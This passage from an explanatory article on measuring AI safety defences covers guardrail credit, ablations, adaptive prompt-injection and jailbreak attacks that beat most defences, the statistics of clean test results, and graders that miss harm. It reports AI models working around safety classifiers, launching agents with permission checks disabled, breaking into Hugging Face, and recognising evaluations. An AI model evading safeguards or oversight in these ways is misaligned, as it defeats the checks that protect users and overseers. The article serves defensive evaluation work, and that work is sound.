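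An average can also hide a failure against the attack that matters most. With the defences in place, Jamshidi and colleagues' risk score fell by 0.15 for attempts to confuse a model about its role but rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions. A company using the defences to protect an email assistant from instructions hidden in messages would therefore have gained nothing, despite the respectable average.

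The run without the mitigation also shows which attacks to count. Yang and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended copy of the application. Otherwise a defence would have got credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

### The case for publishing results before and after mitigation

Outsiders usually can't run these comparisons because they can't get the unprotected model. The research organisation FAR.AI has argued that AI companies should therefore publish both sets of results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of what a model can do before any safety measures are added from tests of whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests and withstands attacks.

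A model may test as safe after mitigation only because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. In that case, the result gives little assurance about the next, more capable version with the same safeguards. Tests after mitigation also can't show how much harm would follow if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. Tests before mitigation show how dangerous the model could be, but not whether the safeguards work.

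Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting how well the finished products resisted dangerous requests, while Google had done the reverse for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models are now old, but the review shows how easily two companies can publish safety results that can't be compared with each other.

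The researchers illustrated their proposal with four models. They first tested each model's knowledge of weapons-relevant chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards, then turned those questions into realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer knowledge questions correctly and also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests.

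This is a good argument for measuring both knowledge and compliance, but it doesn't show what the safeguards contributed. Without the safeguards, GPT-4o might have complied with half of the requests or all of them. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unprotected models and presented the exercise as a demonstration, with arbitrary thresholds for what counted as risky.

A developer could object that "before mitigation" has no clear meaning, since safety training is often mixed with the rest of a model's training. Bowen and colleagues, for example, found no clear definition of Anthropic's "low-refusal" models. A developer might also worry that thieves could use detailed scores to identify which model was worth stealing. The minimum disclosure that Bowen and colleagues ask for would partly address this concern, because a company would only have to say whether a model exceeded a danger threshold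 set in advance. Government institutes would test the unprotected model under strict security. The problem of definition is harder to solve, but a company can at least say exactly which measures it removed for the "before" test.

Even a perfect before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all the safeguards. A company buying a guardrail also needs to know how much the guardrail adds to a model that already refuses many requests.

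### One guardrail with three different shares of the credit

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a cheap way to separate the two. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied expired passwords.) When a typical guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request. Every refusal therefore comes from either the guardrail or the model. The tester can count the fixed messages, count the model's own refusals among the remaining answers, and calculate

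guardrail's share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals).

This takes no new experiments if the tester has kept the answers.

One study tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images, using 100 harmful requests in each condition. The guardrail, the models and the source of the requests stayed the same across conditions, but the material given to the guardrail changed.

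| What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The model refused more of the disguised requests than the guardrail did, although a results table would normally list the total as the defence's result. When the request was in an image, the text-only guardrail refused none. With that guardrail, the system built on one of the models, InternVL3-8B, refused 91 of 100 such requests, and all 91 refusals came from the model. With a guardrail that could read images, the system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guardrail. A buyer who saw only the scores of 91 and 100 would probably think that both guardrails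 worked.

The difference became obvious with a model that refused less. Without a guardrail, Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in images. The rate was 59% with one text-only guardrail, 61% with another, and 2% with the guardrail that could read images.

The text-only guardrails were switched on during these tests and could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in text, but they never received the images. They blocked none of the image requests, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were harmless but chosen to look suspicious, and 100 were ordinary. A daily check with a text message would have missed this problem. Checks that a guardrail is running should therefore also confirm that it receives every kind of input the model does.

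### Why a share of refusals is not harm prevented

Counting the requests a guardrail blocks can overstate its effect, because the model might have refused some of them anyway. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests with disguised requests, the WildGuard guardrail blocked 28 of 100, but the number of harmful answers fell only from 57 to 48. About 19 of the blocked requests would therefore not have produced a harmful answer even without the guardrail. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the guardrail reduced successful attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points, though the 9-point reduction was small enough to be chance.

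The share can also be low in a very safe system. If the model refuses every harmful request, a guardrail that never acts has a share of 0%, but users are still protected. That protection comes from the model, so it isn't evidence that the guardrail would protect users of a different model.

The formula also doesn't count the harmless requests that a guardrail blocks, so a program that blocked everything would get a share of 100%. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in text, and the guardrail that could read images blocked 11 of 100 when they were sent as images.

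The share helps show which part of the system refused requests, and a low share is a good reason to look further. To learn how much harm the guardrail prevented, a tester still has to compare harmful answers with and without it. Zhang and colleagues report both, but each of their conditions had only 100 requests, and another AI model judged which answers were harmful, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other products. The counts for disguised and plain requests barely changed when the researchers repeated that part of the experiment.

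### How a tester can make a guardrail look better than it is

The researchers produced the 99% share by giving the guardrail the plain request while the model received the disguised one. That share could not occur in a live product, where the company has only the disguised request.

This change made WildGuard look far more effective, although the guardrail itself had not improved. It reduced successful attacks by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the plain request, compared with 9 to 20 points when given what an attacker would send.

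A defence called ECSO lost almost all of its apparent benefit in the realistic test, where it had no access to the plain request. ECSO asks the model to check its own answer and write a safer one if it finds a problem. With access to the plain request, it reduced successful attacks by 8 to 38 points. Without that access, the changes ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none was distinguishable from chance. On one of Google's Gemini models, the apparent benefit shrank from 63 points to 3.

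Zhang and colleagues predicted that the extra information would help ECSO recognise harmful answers, but it made no measurable difference to recognition. Where they could trace the benefit, it came mainly from the step in which the model wrote its replacement answer. At that step the model was answering the plain request, so the test no longer measured resistance to the disguised request.

Testers can make this mistake without meaning to. ECSO's reference software stores only one version of each request, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. A widely used set of test attacks stores both versions but doesn't label which is which. Zhang and colleagues examined that set and four other testing programs and found no published result that the problem had inflated, so the problem may be rare. It is still worth checking for because the check is easy. A buyer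 can ask the tester for the exact input that the guardrail received and compare it with what the guardrail would receive in the buyer's own product.

One defence rewords each request several times and takes a majority vote among the answers. It cut the success rate of one type of attack from 57% to 2 or 3%, whether or not the voting step could see the plain request, but it did much less against another type.

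### Removing one layer at a time

Many systems have more than one layer of protection. An ablation removes one layer and keeps everything else the same, to see what that layer contributed. A system with five layers needs six runs, one with every layer on and five with a different layer removed each time.

Yang and colleagues did this for web applications with defences at three layers: a gateway that screens incoming requests, the application itself, and the operating system underneath. They tested 64 attacks not used in building the defences. With all three layers on, four attacks (6%) succeeded. The success rate rose to 14% without the application layer, 20% without the gateway and 31% without the operating-system layer. However, the application layer mattered for only one of the six applications, Jenkins, so its average effect is a poor guide to the other five.

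Testing safety layers by removing one at a time can give the wrong answer when two layers stop the same attacks. If a company removes either layer, the other still stops those attacks. The company might conclude that both are useless, remove both, and let the attacks through.

An interaction formula helps to detect this. Jamshidi and colleagues give one for two protections, *a* and *b*:

interaction = joint effect − (effect of *a* alone + effect of *b* alone)

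Here an effect is the reduction compared with having neither protection. They measure the reduction in the attack surface, a score for how exposed the system is, but the effect can also be a reduction in successful attacks. They read a positive result as a sign that the protections complement each other and a negative one as a sign of overlap.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 attacks succeed when a system has neither of two filters. The formula gives different results depending on which attacks the filters stop:

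| What the filters stop | Successes with A alone | Successes with B alone | Successes with both | Interaction | Extra successes if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 attacks | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Half each, independently | 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| A different 20 attacks each | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One route each, and attackers use whichever is open | 40 | 40 | 0 | +40 | 40 |

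An ablation, which removes one filter at a time, gives both filters a score of zero when they stop the same 20 attacks, although together they prevent 20 successes. Ablation can also overcount, which is common when attackers adapt. If one filter covers text and the other covers images, for example, attackers might use whichever route is open, so that neither filter prevents any successes alone but together they stop every attack. The ablation then gives each filter a score of 40, or 80 in total, when there were only 40 successes to prevent.

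Two filters can have a negative interaction even when they work independently, because each has fewer attacks left to stop once the other has acted. If *N* attacks succeed without protection and two independent filters stop fractions *f* and *g* of them, the interaction is −*N* × *f* × *g*. In the second row, that is −40 × ½ × ½, or −10. Only a result clearly more negative than that suggests that the filters tend to stop the same attacks.

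With more layers, a complete answer requires a run for every combination, or 32 runs for five layers. Yang and colleagues found overlaps with fewer runs. When a rule blocked an attack, they switched off that rule and replayed the attack, repeating this until the attack succeeded or no other rule blocked it. For one Jenkins vulnerability, they tried four new attacks on each layer separately. The application's rule stopped all four, the operating system's stopped two and the gateway's stopped one. Because the gateway acts first, an ordinary log of any attack it blocked wouldn't show whether the other layers would have stopped that attack too.

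The replays also show which attacks only one rule can stop, and the company has to keep that rule. It can consider removing a rule if other rules stop all the attacks it stops, but it should test the complete system again after each removal, since two such rules may be each other's only backup. It may also decide to keep both. A second layer that stops the same attacks adds nothing while the first is running, but it would have been useful during the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off, unless the same setting had switched it off too.

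## Testing against an opponent who adapts

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used fixed sets of attacks. These are useful for checking whether a guardrail is connected properly, but they tend to overstate how well a defence will hold up against real attackers. Developers often build a defence with known attacks in mind and may even train it on them, whereas real attackers try something else when an attack fails. An adaptive test uses adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their tactics to get past it.

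Lists of attacks also go out of date. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard prompt injection in AgentDojo, a common test for AI agents, never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. Any guardrail tested on that model with only this attack would therefore have appeared to stop every attack. An automated attacker that could learn from its failures succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same model, also with no added defence.

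### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

Researchers first ran into this problem with programs that label pictures. A very small change to a picture can cause such a program to mislabel it. For years people published defences that failed once somebody attacked them seriously. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed new techniques and broke a series of recent defences. At that time about a third of new defences had faced an attack designed specifically for them, up from almost none in 2017.

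By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence included tests against attacks designed to defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these better tests had led to better defences. It reports attacks that got past all thirteen of the defences it examined, each of which had passed peer review at a leading conference. Under attack, most of the defended programs were no more accurate than undefended ones, so those defences added no protection. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

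Many of those authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had their attack search for the highest value of a score that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have missed a working attack. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that a tester has to study each defence rather than rely on a standard program.

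Several papers recommended combining a new defence with adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. Many of these combinations resisted attacks less well than adversarial training alone.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to fixed lists. Nasr and colleagues considered the testing worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Their team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, released its results in October 2025 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

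Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested each defence with the kind of attack judged most likely to work. One automated attacker was a language model that proposed an attack and revised it after each result, up to 800 times per scenario. More than 500 people also competed online to break defences, for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and this model attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one. The model succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual contestant in 75%.

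The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show how little the standard attack revealed. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, to check whether the defence makes it less useful.

| Defence | Success of the standard attack | Success of the automated adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
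| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both had perfect scores against the standard attack. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like PIGuard would keep their advantage if they were tuned to block an acceptable number of harmless messages.

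Training a model to resist prompt injection did no better. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way. The training cut the standard attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the adaptive attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, still cut the adaptive attacker's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-based defences give no more protection than having no defence, which seems too strong in this case. However, they also report large differences between runs and expect that a bigger budget would raise the attacker's success rate. They left out systems that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on such systems were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Those systems suit only some tasks, but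 they are a reason not to conclude that every defence fails.

### A defence that held up better

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that each get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

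Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers for a prize of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In a test of 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the new version cut the success rate from 86% without classifiers to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

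The 4.4% came from a fixed set of attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put the system online for a week and invited the public to break it. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past at least one of eight questions. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three later ones. They counted a serious weakness whenever a single strategy got answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

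| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

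Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version of Constitutional Classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% more computation.

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the versions protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between versions. The counts are also small. If the newest version were no better than the one in the first row, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts.

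Others have since broken some of these systems. In the reward programme, 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak for the version in the third row, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that also produced a universal jailbreak. On a set of harmful questions, the average score for dangerous detail rose from 0% to 68% once the researchers added some basic prompting. The attack cost about $330 to run.

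Nasr and colleagues did not test these classifiers, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Anthropic's contestants also had to do more than attackers in AgentDojo, who can succeed by getting an agent to send one unwanted email. The contestants needed detailed answers to every question. The programmer Simon Willison objected to that requirement at the time, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The later count of serious weaknesses partly addresses his objection.

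### Choices that change the result

**What the attacker knows.** Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since designs leak and people can probe a product until they understand it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without being told about it and 95% of the time with a full description. A tester can also give the attacker too much information. Nasr and colleagues, when attacking the filters, gave the automated attacker each filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. It makes sense to test with and without such inside information and report both results. But the competition suggests that developers shouldn't rely on secrecy, because the contestants got past every defence without being told which ones they faced.

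Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, more than how hard it was to break. Someone deciding whether to buy the defence needs to know both. A useful report gives the success rate after ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts, along with the hours and money spent. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks took a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, but a program can make 46 attempts very quickly. By contrast, a person took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's newest classifiers.

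The developers know the defence best and should try to break it themselves, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, but they also have the most to lose if they succeed. A public competition brings in ideas the developers would not have had, but it may still miss what a few specialists can find, as happened with Anthropic's third version. In 2025 people were generally better than programs at breaking defences. That may no longer be true, since AI models have improved so much, and the British institute's automated attack did something that thousands of hours of human effort had achieved only once. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how well language models can break published defences on their own. A tester who can afford it should use developers, outside specialists and current AI models.

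An automated attacker's results need checking, because it may learn to get high scores from the scoring program with attacks that don't work. Nasr and colleagues saw this during development, and they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

**When to stop.** The tester should set the attack budget beforehand, base it on the attackers named in the claim, and use all of it, even if the attacks stop improving. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, but they thought that restarting it several times would have found more attacks. Anthropic's public test would have had a perfect result if it had ended after five days. The tester should also continue after an early success, because the number and variety of successful attacks are informative too. If the developer repairs the defence during the test, the tester has to restart the count. The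 next section discusses how much an unsuccessful attack proves.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a success. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). Willison (2026) noted that within days of the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal. Both accounts could be accurate, because the tests had looked for universal jailbreaks and the government acted on a narrower kind.

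### Whether a beaten defence still stops ordinary misusers

Developers often reply that few real attackers have the skill or patience of a prizewinning contestant. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters can be worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The British institute makes a similar point about its own attack, which took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist people less skilled than that researcher.

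This reply may well be right for a particular defence, but it is a claim about a different attacker, so it needs its own evidence. The simplest way to get that evidence is to compare how often crude attacks succeed with and without the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON and PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard attack from 30% to zero, which supports the reply. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor left it between 26% and 28%, so on that model there is little sign that they stop even an attacker who copies a published example.

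The competition also gives a rough indication of how well these defenses hold back less skilled attackers, since many of the submissions probably came from inexperienced people. The share of submissions that succeeded fell on five of the six models with MELON in place, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, but rose on five of the six with PromptGuard. The rise probably doesn't mean that PromptGuard helped attackers, since contestants chose what to submit and how often, and may have learned from one challenge to the next. But these figures don't support the idea that PromptGuard holds back less skilled attackers.

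Once someone posts a jailbreak that took an expert to find, ordinary misusers can use it too. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking takes this into account. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can get it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of access, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

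To show that a defence stops ordinary misusers, a developer should test it against jailbreaks already in circulation. A fixed list suits this purpose if the tester keeps it current and the developer hasn't trained on it. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the jailbreaks the security firm 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum, but the trend suggests that copying an old jailbreak has become much less likely to work. A better test would give novices a few days and an internet connection and compare how many get usable answers with and without the defence.

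It matters whether a jailbreak produces usable answers, because getting round a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Anthropic's contestants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, but a real misuser would have to try the instructions to find out.

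Account bans could also stop people who need many attempts. The British institute used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and notes that an ordinary OpenAI account would probably have been banned after repeated blocks. If a developer relies on bans, testers should leave them on and record how far attackers get before losing an account and how easily they can open another.

Even good evidence about ordinary misusers is more useful for some harms than for others. A filter that stops nine out of ten would-be fraudsters prevents a lot of fraud. But if a filter stops nine out of ten people seeking help with a biological weapon, the person who gets through may have the training to use the answer.

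## How much a clean test result proves

A chatbot that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, may still have a true failure rate above zero. If it gives a harmful answer to one such request in a thousand, it has a 59% chance of refusing all 520. A clean result does rule out high failure rates, though, and a tester can calculate which ones.

### The rule of three

The usual method for interpreting a test with no failures comes from medicine. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this method in *JAMA* in 1983, in an article called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

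If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The second line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. For 520 clean prompts, the bound is just under 0.6%, or one failure in 174 requests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 6%.

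The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, and the true rate may be far lower. Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how the system is used. A system that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month could have a clean run on AdvBench and still give almost 600 harmful answers a month.

### Comparing a risky system with one half as risky

Someone deciding whether to release a system also wants to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two possibilities. Either the system is risky and fails at rate *p*, or it is half as risky and fails at rate *p*/2. Kaur chose half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the risky system divided by the chance of one from the better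 system:

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

The tester multiplies the odds that the system is the risky one by this ratio. If *p* is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts the odds have halved, and after 458 they have fallen tenfold. A tester who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would then put the chance that the system is the risky one at 9%.

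A clean result is much less informative when failures are rarer. If *p* is 0.1%, the risky system has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, and the better one has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so the tester's probability that the system is the risky one falls only from 50% to 44%.

It takes more clean prompts to tell a system apart from one half as risky than from one that never fails. If the alternative never failed, 230 clean prompts would be enough to cut the odds of a 1% failure rate tenfold. But a mitigation that is supposed to halve a harm has to be judged against the half-as-risky alternative, and estimating the reduction in harm by comparing groups with and without the mitigation takes even more trials.

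The answer also depends on how likely the tester thought it was, before the test, that the system was risky. Someone who was 90% sure would still put the chance at 47% after a tenfold reduction in the odds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should state such starting beliefs openly, because supposedly neutral ones can lead to conflicting recommendations. The required reduction also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky system would be a hundred times worse than delaying a good one, a tester who starts at even odds should want a hundredfold reduction. Kaur's formula puts this at 915 clean prompts when *p* is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

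A single failure doesn't always count against a system. If *p* is 1%, the risky system should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a system that fails only once is probably the better one, and the odds that it is risky fall almost sevenfold. If *p* is 0.1%, one failure raises those odds by about half. A clean run would lower them by less, so testers looking for rare harms learn more from one confirmed failure than from hundreds of refusals.

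### Attacks that beat good and bad systems alike

The same calculation works for attackers who adapt. Suppose an expert's attack campaign has a 0.9 chance of breaking a risky system and a 0.1 chance of breaking a good one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9, so the odds that the system is risky fall ninefold. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list would take about 4,400 clean prompts if the risky system failed on 0.1% of prompts.

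If the campaign instead has a 0.9 chance of breaking either system, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and the odds don't change. The expert breaks nearly everything, so a system that survives was probably lucky, whichever kind it is. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. An attack that never succeeds, like the standard AgentDojo attack on GPT-5 Mini, is equally uninformative.

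A tester can measure the first of the two rates with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. For a filter, the obvious control is the same product with the filter off. Kaur notes that AI companies often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a system known to be good. If the tester knows only an upper limit for this rate, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of how much the test proves.

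In these calculations, one trial is a whole attack campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with another person or another random seed and no shared notes. The thousands of hours of attacks on Claude Fable 5 before its launch should be counted this way. A report of "198,000 attempts" likewise measures effort, so 198,000 should not be used as the number of trials in the rule of three.

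### Prompts that are near-copies of each other

All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent, the test resembles real use, the grader recognises harm, and the model behaves as it would with real users. The trials are often not independent, because test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template.

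Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as rough and recommends modeling the clustering directly where it matters.

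A real test can be far more repetitive. Willison (2025) quoted the system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, and the model often said it recognised a test. If all variants of a scenario always gave the same result, a clean result would amount to three trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 63%.

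Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer, but the company had sampled five answers to each. Kaur points out that readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is the rate users would care about because they receive individual answers.

### A test unlike real use

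A clean result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. If other kinds of prompts cause the harm, adding more prompts of the tested kinds won't reveal it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is partly expected, since the tests imitate attackers and most people aren't attackers. No one knows how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

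Some failures also appear only in long working sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company, while monitoring its own use of the models, caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Even if 520 test prompts had perfectly represented that work, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of showing none of these actions.

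A test can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for developers and is seeking the deeper access it recommends, but the point about timing holds regardless.

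### A grader that misses harm

Testers usually have another program grade the answers. If that program catches only a share *s* of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after *n* clean tests rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *s*).

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 answers. Two older Llama models had each answered AdvBench's 520 requests under an automated attack, and one of the researchers judged 48 of the answers harmful.

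| Grader | Harmful answers missed, out of 48 | Upper bound after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 0.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 1.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 2.1% |

The last column applies the formula above to Wan and colleagues' counts as if each grader missed harmful answers at random, but the misses were concentrated in particular topics. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. A clean result from that grader would be almost no evidence about misinformation, however many prompts the tester used. The labels come from one person, and other people might have labeled some answers differently.

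The results of other checks vary. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts re-marked 270 answers and found 26 harmful ones that the automatic judge had passed, which the paper's other figures imply was about 13% of the harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than chance on answers to adversarial attacks. But people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the study is better evidence of false alarms than of misses. False alarms make attacks look more successful than they are, so they can't turn a bad result into a clean one.

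A tester can measure how much a grader misses by giving it answers already known to be harmful, including some for each kind of harm the claim covers. The system without the mitigation is a better source of these answers than a clean run, which contains few or none.

### A model that recognises the test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but a model may recognise one without behaving differently.

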